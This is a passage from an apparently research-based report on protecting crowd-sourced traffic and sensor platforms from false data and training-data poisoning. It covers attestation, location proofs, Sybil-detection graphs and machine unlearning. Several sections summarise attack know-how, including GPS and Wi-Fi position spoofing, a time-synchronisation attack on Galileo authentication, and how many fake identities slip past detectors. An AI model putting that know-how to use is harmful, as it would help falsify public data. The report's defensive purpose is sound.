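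The classifiers in these tests rejected some honest reports as well as false ones. The tests used real temperature readings from sensors in a convention centre and added false reports that averaged one degree higher, with malicious contributors making up 40% of the total. Three of the four classifiers were right about 90% of the time. One of these, a support vector machine, caught every false report but rejected three of 20 honest ones. A neural network rejected five of the 20. The samples are small, but a city that discarded 15–25% of its honest readings would lose a good deal of coverage on quiet streets.

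The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose a traffic platform sees 1,000 sudden slowdowns, of which five are false, and its detector catches 90% of false jams and wrongly flags only 5% of real ones. It would flag four or five false jams and about 50 real ones, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be for real jams. If the platform deleted every flagged slowdown, it would hide those real jams from drivers. These figures are invented, but any platform with few attacks and many real jams will have the same difficulty.

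The platform can look for signs of a jam that are harder to fake. A real jam usually spreads to the road behind it, and phones that arrive later also slow down. A false jam on one street may lack these signs, although an attacker with enough accounts could imitate them on neighbouring streets. The signs also take time to appear, which makes them too slow for a live map.

A platform can take longer to check data before training on it than before showing it on a live map. It could show a doubtful jam on the map but keep the readings out of the historical record until it had seen what happened on the surrounding streets. It could then review several weeks of reports together, which would make it more likely to notice accounts that always agree with one another when they disagree with everyone else. Comparing contributors should therefore work better against data poisoning than against live manipulation,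 at least where enough honest people use the road to provide a comparison.

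## Can a device prove that its data are genuine?

Comparing reports works badly when one person controls most of the accounts on a street. A platform can also ask each device for cryptographic evidence, called attestation, of the hardware and software behind its reading. Attestation can force an attacker to use a real phone for each false contributor, but the phone can still report a false value.

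### Signing a reading

A traffic laboratory at Portland State University in Oregon was studying commutes with data from a few city-owned cars, and data from residents would have filled the gaps. Its director, Rob Bertini, asked whether a driver who wanted an uncongested route to himself would be better off tampering with his data. *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing* (2009), by Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, quotes his question and proposes trusted hardware as an answer.

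They used a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that signs data with a private key it never releases. Phones didn't yet contain such chips, so the team put one on a small sensor board with a thermometer and a GPS receiver, and linked the board to a Nokia tablet by Bluetooth.

In general, a signed reading works like this:

1. The maker puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the chip can produce one.
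2. The device reads its sensor and combines the value x with the time t and a sequence number n, which rises with every message: m = (x, t, n).
3. The device computes a digest, h = H(m). This is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes.
4. The chip signs the digest, and the device sends the message and the signature.
5. The server computes the digest again from the message, checks the signature against it, and checks that n is higher than the last number it accepted from that device.

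If someone changes a reading from 50 km/h to 10 km/h in transit, the signature no longer matches. An attacker who generates a new key has no certificate for it, and one who resends yesterday's reading has the wrong sequence number.

The time of a measurement is harder to prove, because a device's clock can be wrong. The server can send a random number, called a challenge, and require the device to include it in the signed message. If the challenge leaves at 8:00:00 and the message arrives at 8:00:05, the chip must have signed it within those five seconds. The sensor may still have taken the measurement earlier, if altered software stored the value and had the chip sign it later.

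In the 2009 prototype, a temperature and a position took up 10 bytes, and the digest and signature used to prove them genuine added 276. Signing 100 readings together cuts this overhead from about 28 times the data to about 28% of it. The board took nearly two seconds to sign ten readings, so it could keep up with one reading per second only by signing readings in batches.

A signature protects the data only after the chip receives them. If altered software gives the chip an invented speed, the chip will sign it. Dua and colleagues therefore planned a second check, in which the chip signs a digest of all the software the board loaded at start-up, and the server compares it with the approved version. They had not yet built this check. *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems* (Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, 2014) describes a later version, in which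 they had permanently disabled every way of reprogramming the board.

Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman proposed two designs in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010). According to their patent application, *Trusted Sensors* (2011), one design needs only a TPM and a virtualised environment, which separates the sensor software from the rest of the device. The other builds the signing hardware into the sensor itself, which is more secure but requires new sensors.

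Even a sensor that signs its own readings can report false data. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), point out that some GPS devices have a simulated mode that reports false locations. The signed message therefore has to include the sensor's settings. Their system, built for the ARM chips common in phones, read and signed the GPS position in a protected part of the processor that the operating system and apps could not reach.

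Signatures also cause trouble when a phone summarises its readings before sending them, because the summary no longer matches what the chip signed. In the 2014 design, the phone sends unsigned summaries but keeps the signed readings, and the server demands the readings behind a random share q of the summaries. If the phone lies in a share p of them, the server catches it on average after

1 / (pq)

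summaries. With q at 20% and a phone that lies half the time, that is ten summaries, five of them false. A phone that lies less often lasts longer, but it still gets caught after about five lies. In the team's tests, the server caught a lying phone within its first six false summaries.

### What current phones and watches offer

Phones now have protected keys. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes App Attest, the company's service for apps. An iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected component, creates a key pair for the app. Apple checks data about the device and certifies the key with a certificate that also identifies the app. The phone can then sign the app's messages without contacting Apple. The developer's server supplies a challenge and checks that a counter keeps rising, much as in the 2009 design.

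Google's equivalent is the Play Integrity API. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, it returns verdicts on whether the app is unmodified and whether it is running on a genuine, certified device. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* sets out what each verdict on the device has required since May 2025:

- "Basic" means a physical Android device with a hardware-backed key. Its owner may have modified the operating system.
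- "Device" also requires a certified operating system and a locked bootloader, the program that starts the system.
- "Strong" also requires a security update within the past year.

Android Authority reports that before the change, developers could choose whether to enforce the hardware-backed checks, and banking apps often did. The checks are now the baseline for every app that uses the service on a phone with Android 13 or later.

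Google's and Apple's attestation services are poorly suited to checking every speed reading. Google allows an app 10,000 requests a day unless the developer obtains a higher limit, so an app with 100,000 phones could check each one only once every ten days on average. Apple's signatures have no such limit, but they use processor time, and Apple advises against making too many. A traffic app could attest each phone once and then sign readings in batches.

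Both services verify the app and the device, but not the sensor. App Attest signs whatever message the app supplies, and a traffic app gets its position from the operating system. Today's services therefore provide less assurance about the sensor than the trusted GPS that Liu and colleagues built.

Some wearables have the same protection. Apple's documentation page *isSupported* lists the Apple Watch from watchOS 9 onwards, and Google includes Wear OS, its operating system for watches. A fitness band that runs neither system gets no attestation from these services. If it sends its step counts to a phone, the phone can prove that the receiving app is genuine but not that the counts came from a genuine band. To prove that, the band would need its own key, as the Portland sensor board had.

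### What the checks stop

The checks work very differently on an emulator, a modified app, a farm of real phones and a real sensor beside a heater.

| Source of false data | Hardware key | App check | Device check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator on a computer | Stops it | May pass it | Stops it | Messages that a compromised real phone signs for the emulator |
| Modified app on an ordinary phone | Passes it | Stops it | Passes it | False input to the unmodified app |
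| Farm of real phones | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it | Every reading, at the cost of one phone per contributor |
| Real sensor beside a heater | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it | Every reading |

An emulator has no key that Apple or Google has certified. If Police Detector had required one, the 86 fake users that Khan and colleagues created on an emulator would have failed at step 5. But Apple warns that a compromised phone can produce valid attestations for modified apps running elsewhere. Google similarly warns that a phone that passes only the basic check could be acting as a proxy for a virtual phone.

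Apple counters brokers with a fraud metric, an approximate count of the keys that an app has had attested on one device in the past 30 days. If a platform treats each key as one contributor, a broker that serves 300 false contributors needs 300 keys, which raises the count. The count also rises when honest people reinstall the app or restore their phones, so Apple recommends investigating high values instead of blocking users automatically.

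A modified app must carry a different developer's signature, which attestation reveals. But an attacker can often avoid modifying the app by automating input on its screen or using a separate program to give it false GPS coordinates. If that program doesn't alter the traffic app or the operating system, the app and device checks may still pass.

**A farm of real phones** passes every check, as Weckert's 99 phones presumably would have. Attestation only raises the attacker's costs, because real phones are more expensive than emulators. With effective attestation, the 1,000 virtual cars that Wang and colleagues ran on Waze would have needed 1,000 phones, or $50,000 at an assumed $50 each. But the false jam at the Technion took only 15 drivers, whose phones would cost $750, and one phone was enough on an empty road. Attestation therefore protects busy roads much better than quiet streets.

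A real sensor beside a heater also passes every check, because the device is genuine and reports exactly what it measured. Liu and colleagues exclude such manipulation from their system's scope. In traffic, the equivalent is a group of drivers who agree to drive slowly. Dua and colleagues do not address this either, but argue that people are much less likely to tamper with the physical world than with software. That seems right for traffic, where attackers have to spend their own time driving, but it is less convincing for air quality, where one person can distort a reading by smoking near the sensor.

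A valid signature shows where a reading came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reading is true.

### Filtering training data by source

Even so, knowing the source helps a platform that trains a model. With signed readings, the platform can keep a reliable provenance record of which device produced each item, when and where, and how the item was processed. It can then test whether each source makes the model better or worse.

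In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues imagine a regulator that places sensors around factories and trains a model to learn how factory emissions affect air quality. A factory manager can't forge a sensor's signature but can release a harmful chemical beside the sensor on days when the city's air is clean. The model would then fail to associate the chemical with bad air.

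Their filter has four steps:

1. Choose a feature that false records are likely to share, such as the device or the factory, and group the data by it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except group k.
3. Compare the two models on test data that the platform trusts.
4. Drop group k if the model does clearly better without it.

In symbols, the platform drops group k if

accuracy without k − accuracy with k > τ

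To choose the threshold τ, Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 trials with groups they knew to be honest, recorded how much accuracy changed each time, and set τ to the mean change plus one standard deviation. If these changes follow a bell curve, the filter would wrongly drop about one honest group in six. This matters little on a busy road, but on a quiet street the dropped group might contain the only honest phone.

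The filter works far better with trusted test data than without it. In one experiment on synthetic data, with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the filter needed at least 100 trusted records to improve the model. With 380, it worked almost as well as removing every false record. In another experiment, with 300 trusted records, the filter still helped when seven out of ten devices were dishonest.

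But trusted data were plentiful in these experiments. In a further test on images of handwritten digits, the trusted and training sets had 120 records each. A platform with that much trusted data could train on it alone. Attestation can't supply trusted records, because a sensor placed beside a heater can still sign its readings. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that the regulator could physically monitor some of the sensors.

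Without trusted data, the platform has to test the models on some of the same records it is trying to check. It sets aside part of each group's data for testing and judges each group using only the other groups' test records, so that a group's own test records can't count in its favor. On the digits, this version improved the model when less than a quarter of the data was false. At a quarter and above, it did no better than no filter.

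False data from one device can also make false data from another look genuine. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a classifier that should have switched from one answer to the other at 0. False records from devices A and B moved the switching point to 4.54. When the filter tested the model without A, accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, because B's false records now counted as errors. A's data therefore appeared genuine. B's did not, so the platform could have removed B and tested A again. But rechecking every device after each removal can be slow. With 1,000 devices, it could take on the order of a million tests instead of 1,000.

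### When an attacker uses many sources

The method assumes that the false data come from a limited number of sources. An attacker with many false contributors can have each one submit so little data that no single source seems to matter.

If 100 contributors supply equal amounts of data, and 80 honestly report 50 km/h while 20 falsely report 10, the average is 42 km/h. If all the false data came from one device, removing it would raise the average to 50. With 20 separate sources, removing one raises it only to 42.3, a change that ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide.

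Baracaldo and colleagues propose testing each source against a small random sample of 10 to 20 others. In a sample of eight honest contributors and two false ones, adding a third false one lowers the average speed from 42 to 39.1 km/h. This change is nine times as large as before. However, small samples also vary more by chance, so the platform has to repeat the test with several samples.

The platform can also group contributors by something broader than the device. All 1,000 virtual cars in the Waze test used the same internet address, so grouping by address would have put them together. An attacker could defeat this by varying the addresses, but the accounts might still share other traits, such as their creation date. If a broad group also contains honest people, the platform loses their data too.

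The evidence still falls short of what a city needs. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated the devices, used synthetic data and images of digits, and assumed that nobody could tamper with the provenance records.

### Removing a contributor's influence later

A platform may discover only after training that a contributor sent false data. Deleting that contributor's records does not change what the model has already learned from them. Retraining the model without the records is certain to remove their influence, but it can be slow and expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve nearly the same result by adjusting the existing model.

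Wang, Rockafellar and Ban (2025), in *Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction*, give the records to be removed a weight η. At η = 1, the model uses them fully, and at η = 0, it is as if they had never been there. The method calculates how the trained settings θ respond as η starts to fall, then extrapolates to zero. For a model without constraints, the adjustment is

Δθ ≈ H⁻¹ g

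Here g is the slope of the loss on the removed records, and H measures how sharply the loss on all the data curves.

In the earlier side-street example, the record has 54 mornings at 40 km/h and six false ones at 12, so the model learns 37.2 km/h. With squared error as the loss, g is 6 × 2 × (37.2 − 12) = 302.4 and H is 2 × 60 = 120. The adjustment is 302.4 / 120 = 2.5 km/h, which brings the learned speed to 39.7. Retraining without the false mornings would give exactly 40. The estimate falls short because H still includes those mornings. For a simple average, a platform could subtract them and divide again, but this shortcut doesn't work for a neural network.

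Wang and colleagues extend the method to traffic models with constraints, including equations that describe traffic flow, by solving a simpler optimisation problem that keeps the adjusted model within those constraints.

They tested it on a small neural network that reconstructs traffic speeds on a stretch of the I-80 highway in California. They removed 10% of the training data and compared three models on the rest.

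| Model | Error in reconstructed speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.7% | – |
| Retrained without the removed data | 14.2% | 332 seconds |
| Unlearned | 16.7% | 92 seconds |

Unlearning achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in just over a quarter of the time. Few platforms would accept the larger error to save four minutes, but Wang and colleagues expect unlearning to save more time with larger networks. The test did not involve an attack, and they leave defence against poisoning to future work.

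Unlearning depends on provenance, because the platform has to identify which records to remove. If it has anonymized its records, it may be unable to find everything that one device sent. Unlearning also can't restore data that the platform never received. If a falsely reported traffic jam sent honest drivers down other streets, removing the false reports won't supply the readings those drivers would have sent from the street they avoided.

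### The cost to residents

Signing readings makes it harder to keep contributors anonymous. Liu and colleagues note that a signature may identify the person who made it. Apple describes its attestation as anonymised, but a server that checks a rising counter has to recognise the same key each time. It can therefore link one phone's readings, perhaps until the owner reinstalls the app, and a long trail of positions can reveal a home and a workplace. Some cryptographic methods let a server verify a signature without learning who signed it, but they would make it harder to remove one contributor's data later.

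Checking a device's software can reveal private information too. Dua and colleagues cite the security experts Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, who criticised trusted hardware partly because it could compromise privacy. To verify one program, a TPM may have to report everything else the device is running. This was one reason the team kept its sensor board separate from the phone.

Attestation also excludes people. A phone may fail because its maker has stopped issuing updates or its owner has installed a different operating system. Google estimated that its 2025 changes would reduce "device" passes by about 0.4% and "strong" passes by about 14.5%. These figures leave out phones that already failed under the old rules, so the total share that fail may be higher. If people with older phones are concentrated in poorer districts, a city that required the strong verdict would lose the most data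 there.

A platform can accept a phone's data without fully trusting it. Google suggests treating devices differently according to how far the developer trusts them, and Apple advises against blocking users without a fuller assessment. A city could accept readings from unattested phones but limit their combined weight. If four attested phones report 40 km/h and 20 unattested ones report 5 km/h, a plain average gives 10.8 km/h. Capping the unattested phones at a quarter of the total weight raises the estimate to about 31 km/h. In 2009, Dua and colleagues raised a similar possibility when they planned to study how many trusted contributors a platform would need to check the rest.

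### Official guidance and law

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from other countries published guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where their data come from, verify that nobody has altered them, and use digital signatures. The guidance is not binding, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Article 10 requires them to document and manage the origin of their data, and Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against attempts to poison training data. A system that controls traffic lights might fall under these rules, but a navigation app's arrival times probably would not. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk traffic systems from August 2026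 to 2 December 2027. Neither the guidance nor the Act requires cities to attest residents' phones.

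## Can a contributor prove where they were?

An attested phone can still sign a false position. A location proof is evidence, other than the device's own claim, that the device was at a given place at a given time. The evidence can come from fixed transmitters, other people's phones or the surroundings. It is harder to forge than a pair of coordinates, but it does not show that the reading sent with it is true.

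### How a position can be false

The easiest way to falsify a reported position is in software. Android has a mock-location function that lets developers test apps without travelling, and *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes it as a legal and easy way to simulate false positions.

An attacker can also imitate the satellites. A receiver estimates its distance from each one by how long the signal took to arrive:

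distance = speed of light × travel time

A satellite receiver calculates its position from signal travel times, so a timing error of one microsecond becomes a distance error of about 300 metres. In satellite spoofing, a transmitter sends signals in the correct format, usually stronger than the real ones, with timing that matches a different place. The receiver then reports that place as its position.

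False satellite signals can mislead phones. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident at a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, where someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly. Phones within about ten metres locked on to it and showed the wrong date or time. In an experiment, researchers sent false positions to a phone that was giving a driver directions, and the driver ended up as much as 1 km from the destination without noticing.

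When phones lose satellite signals, they use nearby Wi-Fi to estimate their position. Liu and Papadimitratos exploited this to move a phone's reported position by jamming the satellite signals and imitating Wi-Fi access points from another place. The attack cost less than $50, while good satellite simulators cost thousands of dollars. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) adds that neither Android nor iOS warned users when their position depended on network signals alone.

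Spoofing can make honest people contribute false data. Raponi and colleagues imagine an attacker who imitates satellite signals at a concert, so that the audience's phones all report being on a street in another city. The attacker could also do the reverse, making phones in a real traffic jam appear to be elsewhere so that the jam disappears from the map. Neither scenario is backed by an experiment. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that a location provider may add spoofed phones' false positions to the database it uses to locate other phones by Wi-Fi, which would poison that database. They did not test whether this happens.

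A phone can detect a false location by checking whether its own signals are consistent. Liu and Papadimitratos calculate many positions from different subsets of satellites, access points and other sources, then compare them with one another and with the phone's motion sensors. This improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over earlier methods, provided that the attacker had left some of the signals alone. The method protects an honest owner from an outsider, but Raponi and colleagues note that an owner who is the attacker can stop or deceive the detection program.

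### What Galileo authenticates

The European satellite system Galileo now lets receivers check that its navigation data are genuine. The service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), and it became operational on 24 July 2025. It covers the data that describe each satellite's orbit and clock, and works roughly like this:

1. The satellite sends its data D with a short tag computed from the data and a secret key: tag = MAC(Kᵢ, D).
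2. A little later, it publishes the key Kᵢ.
3. The receiver computes the tag again and compares the two. It also checks that the key belongs to Galileo's chain, in which applying a one-way function to each key gives the one before it.

A forger can't compute the tag in time because the key is still secret when the data arrive. The receiver therefore needs a reliable clock. If an attacker can make the receiver's clock run late, the receiver will accept data forged with a key that Galileo has already published. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes such an attack, in which the attacker can choose a false place and time and still send valid authentication data.

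Replay is a more basic gap. OSNMA authenticates what the satellite sent, but a receiver's position also depends on when each signal arrived. An attacker can record genuine signals and retransmit them later, which changes the arrival times without altering the authentication tags. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, explains in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that the service makes the signals unpredictable and so harder to replay, but doesn't claim that the service prevents spoofing.

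A separate Galileo service will authenticate the ranging signal itself, which receivers use to measure distance. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal testing began in December 2025, and the Galileo programme plans to encrypt the relevant signal on nearly all its satellites during 2026.

Phones are not yet among the main users of OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) lists professional receivers and the tachographs required in all new EU trucks and buses since December 2025, but no phone. It also mentions a chip for wearables and asset trackers. IoT Insider reported that samples of the chip were available and that mass production was planned for the second half of 2026. Most phones already receive the Galileo signal that carries the authentication data. But Argo and colleagues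 list full authentication across several satellite systems among the methods that don't work on phones, and note that Android phones may give software only part of the navigation messages, or none. OSNMA also doesn't yet cover GPS data.

OSNMA would do little to stop dishonest contributors even if every phone supported it. A phone's owner could still replace the position in software after the receiver had checked the signal. Sending the authenticated messages to the platform wouldn't help either. A satellite broadcasts the same data to every receiver in view, so a copy is almost no evidence of which street the phone was on.

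### Asking a witness

An access point with a short range can provide better evidence. In the simplest design, the phone requests a proof from a café's Wi-Fi access point, which signs a statement that a device with a certain key was in range at a certain time. The platform has to trust the access point and know where it is. Mobile base stations could issue similar proofs, but these would cover a wider area.

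An accomplice in the café could relay the messages to a phone elsewhere, unless the access point also measures how quickly the phone replies. The café's owner could also sign a false proof. *Where Have You Been?* (Hasan and Burns, 2011) therefore adds a witness, another user nearby who endorses the proof.

This makes collusion harder, but all three parties may still be dishonest. *MobChain* (2020) reports that the designers of WORAL, a working system, described it as only 12.5% vulnerable because it fails when all three collude. That figure is probably the share of possible combinations of honest and dishonest parties in which all three are dishonest, which is one in eight. It is not the probability that an attack succeeds, because an attacker who controls all three parties would use that combination every time.

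Access points also have to be where the proof is needed. Wang and colleagues, who ran virtual cars on Waze, rejected proofs that depend entirely on infrastructure because equipping cell towers or installing new equipment across a large area would be impractical.

Other designs use only nearby phones as witnesses, which avoids the cost of equipment but lets an attacker supply the witnesses. Some give each phone a trust score. In LINK, the score rises by a fixed amount when a phone agrees with the majority in a successful proof and falls by a proportion of its value when the phone acts suspiciously. De Viti, Ingo and colleagues (2024) reviewed LINK and several similar systems in *ProLoc* and concluded that an attacker could defeat them all by inventing phones that vouch for one another until they look honest.

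### A map of who has met whom

Wang and colleagues' defence doesn't try to prove every position. It records occasional meetings between phones and uses the pattern of meetings to find accounts with no real phone behind them. Two phones attest a meeting in four steps:

1. The server finds two phones whose reported positions are within about 80 metres of each other.
2. It tells one of them to act as a Wi-Fi hotspot, under a random name that it has just generated.
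3. The other phone scans for Wi-Fi networks and sends the name it receives to the server.
4. If the name is correct, the server records a link between the two accounts.

The team tested the radio part on real phones in cars. When the cars were parked less than 80 metres apart, the second phone always received the name, and at 160 metres it never did. When the cars averaged 65 mph on a highway, the transfer succeeded 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. A scan took one or two seconds.

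Over time, the links form a graph in which each account is a node and each link is weighted by the number of meetings. Virtual cars can claim any number of meetings with one another. But they can't detect a stranger's hotspot, so they connect to the rest of the graph only through real phones that the attacker takes out on the road. Wang and colleagues call these phones gateways.

To use this bottleneck, the platform starts with a few nodes it trusts, such as hotel or public Wi-Fi networks at known addresses. Trust then spreads along the links for a few steps. At each step, node u divides its trust among its neighbours in proportion to the weights:

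trust sent from u to v = trust of u × w(u, v) / total weight of u's links

The platform then divides each account's trust by the total weight of its links and ranks the accounts by the result. The method is adapted from SybilRank, which a social network with tens of millions of users had already used to find fake accounts.

Suppose an honest driver's account has 50 meetings, one of them with a gateway. It sends 2% of its trust to each account it met, including the gateway. If the gateway has met 100 strangers and is linked to 1,000 virtual cars, each virtual car gets 1/1,100 of what the gateway passes on, or less than 0.002% of the driver's trust.

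### How many real phones an attacker needs

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking in a simulation with 10,000 honest users and, in the main experiment, 1,000 virtual cars. They found no large enough public record of people's movements, so they generated the meetings from a standard model in which a few people meet a great many others and most meet few. Ten trusted nodes started the process, and the team ran each experiment 50 times.

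They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen virtual car ranks below a randomly chosen honest user. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The last column of the table is derived from the AUC. In every row, the attacker has one gateway and 50,000 links to honest users.

| Virtual cars | AUC | Honest users ranked below a virtual car, on average |
|---|---|---|
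| 20 | 0.90 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.983 | Fewer than 170 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their system can also identify small groups, but at an AUC of 0.90, the platform would have to remove about 1,000 honest users to remove a typical virtual car from the group of 20. However, 50,000 links amount to five meetings with every honest user, which one phone would be unlikely to manage. A small group with fewer links would probably be easier to find.

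More gateways help the attacker, but hiding 1,000 virtual cars so well that the ranking was no better than guessing took at least 500 real phones. Keeping the AUC below 0.75 with 3,000 virtual cars took 60,000 links spread over 500 phones, or 120 meetings per phone. This makes it expensive to flood a city with false cars, but faking a jam on an empty road takes only one phone, which can genuinely meet other phones like anyone else's.

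The simulation may also overstate the resources an attacker needs. The Wi-Fi test does not prevent a gateway from passing the random name it receives to any number of virtual cars, which could then all claim to have met the same stranger.

Honest people with few links would also rank low. Wang and colleagues suggest giving new accounts less weight in the traffic estimate until they have made some links, which may take only one trip. They suggest treating people who refuse Wi-Fi access in a similar way. They recommended the design to Waze but do not report that Waze adopted it.

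### A test on real encounters

De Viti and colleagues deal with the problem of one phone broadcasting many identities. Their system, ProLoc, also spreads trust through a graph of encounters, which phones record by exchanging Bluetooth signals. In simplified form, the weight that phone g gives to device d is

w(g, d) = Σ 1 / (number of devices that g received)³

The sum covers every period of about eight minutes in which g received a signal from d. If g receives signals from four honest devices and one of the attacker's, the attacker's device gets 1/5³, or 0.008. If the attacker's phone broadcasts 16 identities instead, they get 16/20³ in total, or 0.002, so adding that many identities reduces the attacker's trust.

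The team tested this on 40.8 million Bluetooth signals that 850 phones had recorded from one another between 2013 and 2016. Students at a university in Copenhagen carried the phones. The researchers added a simulated attacker to these data, who controlled up to eight of the phones and had invented a fake copy of each of the 850, with the same pattern of encounters.

ProLoc correctly recognised about 93% of the honest phones and wrongly treated the rest as suspicious. It caught at least 99.8% of the false identities when the attacker controlled up to four phones, and 95.7% when the attacker controlled eight. But if each of the attacker's phones broadcast only one extra identity, ProLoc caught at most one of them, even when there were eight. An attacker could do better still by having each phone use its identities in turn, and De Viti and colleagues calculate that about 10.6 false identities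 per phone would then go undetected. Two phones could therefore supply the 15 false drivers that were enough for the jam at the Technion.

They also prove a limit on the total. ProLoc models trust as a random walk that starts at a trusted phone and continues at each step with probability α. The walk can reach an invented device only by passing through one of the attacker's real phones. It follows that

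trust of all the attacker's devices ≤ trust of the attacker's real phones / (1 − α)

So the attacker can invent any number of devices, but they have to share a limited amount of trust.

ProLoc then proves that a phone was within a certain area. If a witness met the phone at 8:05, the phone must have been within five minutes' travel of the meeting place at 8:00. ProLoc calculates this area from a street map and the witness's own reported positions. In a separate simulation of Copenhagen, with 20% of residents taking part and reporting their position every three minutes, the area's median radius was 75 metres with one witness and 500 metres with five. That is precise enough to show that someone was near a fire, the kind of use De Viti and colleagues have in mind, but a circle with a radius of 500 metres contains many streets.

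ProLoc also assumes that the attacker doesn't know in advance which place will matter. That is reasonable for an unplanned event such as a fire, but a resident who wants less traffic outside their house knows which street to target. De Viti and colleagues leave planned attacks to future work.

### Judging the surroundings

A phone can also submit evidence about its surroundings. *CAPP*, by Handaja and Lagesse, is meant for platforms that pay for data. They cite a man in Japan who set up machines in 2018 to check in non-stop on a shopping app and collected nearly 2.7 million check-ins, worth about $53,500 in store credit.

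Under CAPP, each contributor sends a context package with the data. In the full design, the package includes temperature, humidity, air pressure, light, the magnetic field, and the Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth devices in range. A neural network trained on genuine and falsified packages checks whether the package fits the claimed place and time. This check relies on the platform's own record of what each place is normally like.

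Handaja and Lagesse tested three simpler versions on data that volunteers' phones recorded for a University of Cambridge project. The first used only temperature, the second added humidity, and the third also added air pressure. None used Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which would probably be the most distinctive evidence in a city.

The headline result is an F1 score of 0.93 for the temperature-only version. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of fakes caught:

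F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

But this score came from tests with arbitrary values, such as −9,999 °C, many of which a simple range check would also catch. When the false values were realistic for the place, the best of the three versions had an AUC of 0.69. When another neural network generated the false values from earlier readings, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, which is close to guessing.

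Handaja and Lagesse argue that gathering the data for a realistic fake would take too many resources for most attackers. That seems doubtful for temperature, since anyone can look up a city's weather. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth readings would be harder to make up, but an attacker could visit the street once and reuse what the phone recorded there, at least until the devices in range changed.

### Ninety-nine phones that really are there

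Weckert's handcart would pass every one of these checks, because its 99 phones were on the street and moving at the speed they reported. If the street had a trusted access point, the passers-by all took part in an encounter graph, and the phones authenticated their satellite signals, every phone would receive a genuine proof. The error comes later, when the platform treats 99 slow phones as evidence of many slow cars.

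The platform could count phones that move together as a single vehicle, as Google Maps may have done. If the cart moved at 4 km/h and one car passed at 50, this would raise the average speed from about 4.5 km/h to 27. An encounter graph would help by showing that the phones had travelled together. But the attacker could spread the phones over several carts, and on an empty street a single phone in a pedestrian's pocket could look like a slow car.

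ProLoc's weights would also penalise the phones in the cart. A passer-by's phone that received signals from all 99 phones and four others would give each of them a weight of 1/103³, or less than one millionth. Phones on a crowded train would be penalised in the same way. The penalty may not matter much, since Weckert had borrowed and rented his phones, and such phones could already have been trusted because of their ordinary use.

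### Who met whom

An encounter graph also records people's relationships. It could show that two people spend every Tuesday evening together, or that a journalist met an official.

In Wang and colleagues' design, the random hotspot name keeps strangers from recognising a phone later, but the server knows which two accounts met. The design limits how much data it collects, because each phone needs to make links only occasionally and a link could last for months. The ranking also uses only the number of meetings, so a platform could delete the time and place of each meeting after counting it, though the links themselves would still be sensitive.

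ProLoc gives more protection against other users than against the platform. Phones broadcast temporary identifiers, so a bystander can't track a phone for long. A successful proof reveals a little about where the witnesses were, so users can request proofs only of their own location, and ProLoc limits how often they can do so. But every phone has to upload its positions and encounters to the platform within minutes. De Viti and colleagues argue that a service with its users' location histories can already work out who was near whom. That applies to a large navigation service, but a city that collects occasional noise readings would have to start tracking its contributors to use ProLoc.

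CAPP's full package would include disguised versions, called hashes, of Wi-Fi network names and Bluetooth device addresses. Hashing gives little protection, because anyone who knows a device's address can compute the same hash and search for it. The people whose headphones and watches appear in the package may not have agreed to take part.

Proofs from access points can reveal much less. De Viti and colleagues describe VeriPlace, a system that hides the user's identity from the access point and lets the user give a service only an approximate location. In a noise survey, a proof from a public library's access point would involve no other residents, but it would cover only readings taken near the library.

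## Can independent sensors expose false crowd data?

Simon Weckert's 99 phones could have passed every check on devices and locations, but a traffic camera on the street would have counted hardly any cars, contradicting the jam shown on Google Maps.

A second source helps only if the attacker does not also control it. Google Maps showed false accidents that researchers had entered in Waze, so a city that checked one app against the other would have found the same accidents in both. Two navigation services may also draw on the same phones. Even a source that can be falsified helps if falsifying it takes a different kind of work, such as going to the street or breaking into the city's network, because adding accounts doesn't make that work easier.

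### Counting vehicles in Manhattan

Tavori and colleagues at Columbia University presented a test of this idea at a vehicle-security symposium in August 2026. They compared New York's street cameras with a feed from TomTom, a navigation company that estimates speeds from GPS data.

The city publishes periodic frames instead of continuous video, and each frame is only 352 by 240 pixels. The frames don't give speeds directly, so a program counts the vehicles in view every 15 seconds. TomTom's feed gives the current speed on each stretch of road as a fraction of the free-flow speed, which is the speed of unobstructed traffic. The team turned this into a congestion value between 0 and 1:

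g = 1 − current speed / free-flow speed

If traffic on a street with a free-flow speed of 50 km/h is moving at 40, g is 0.2.

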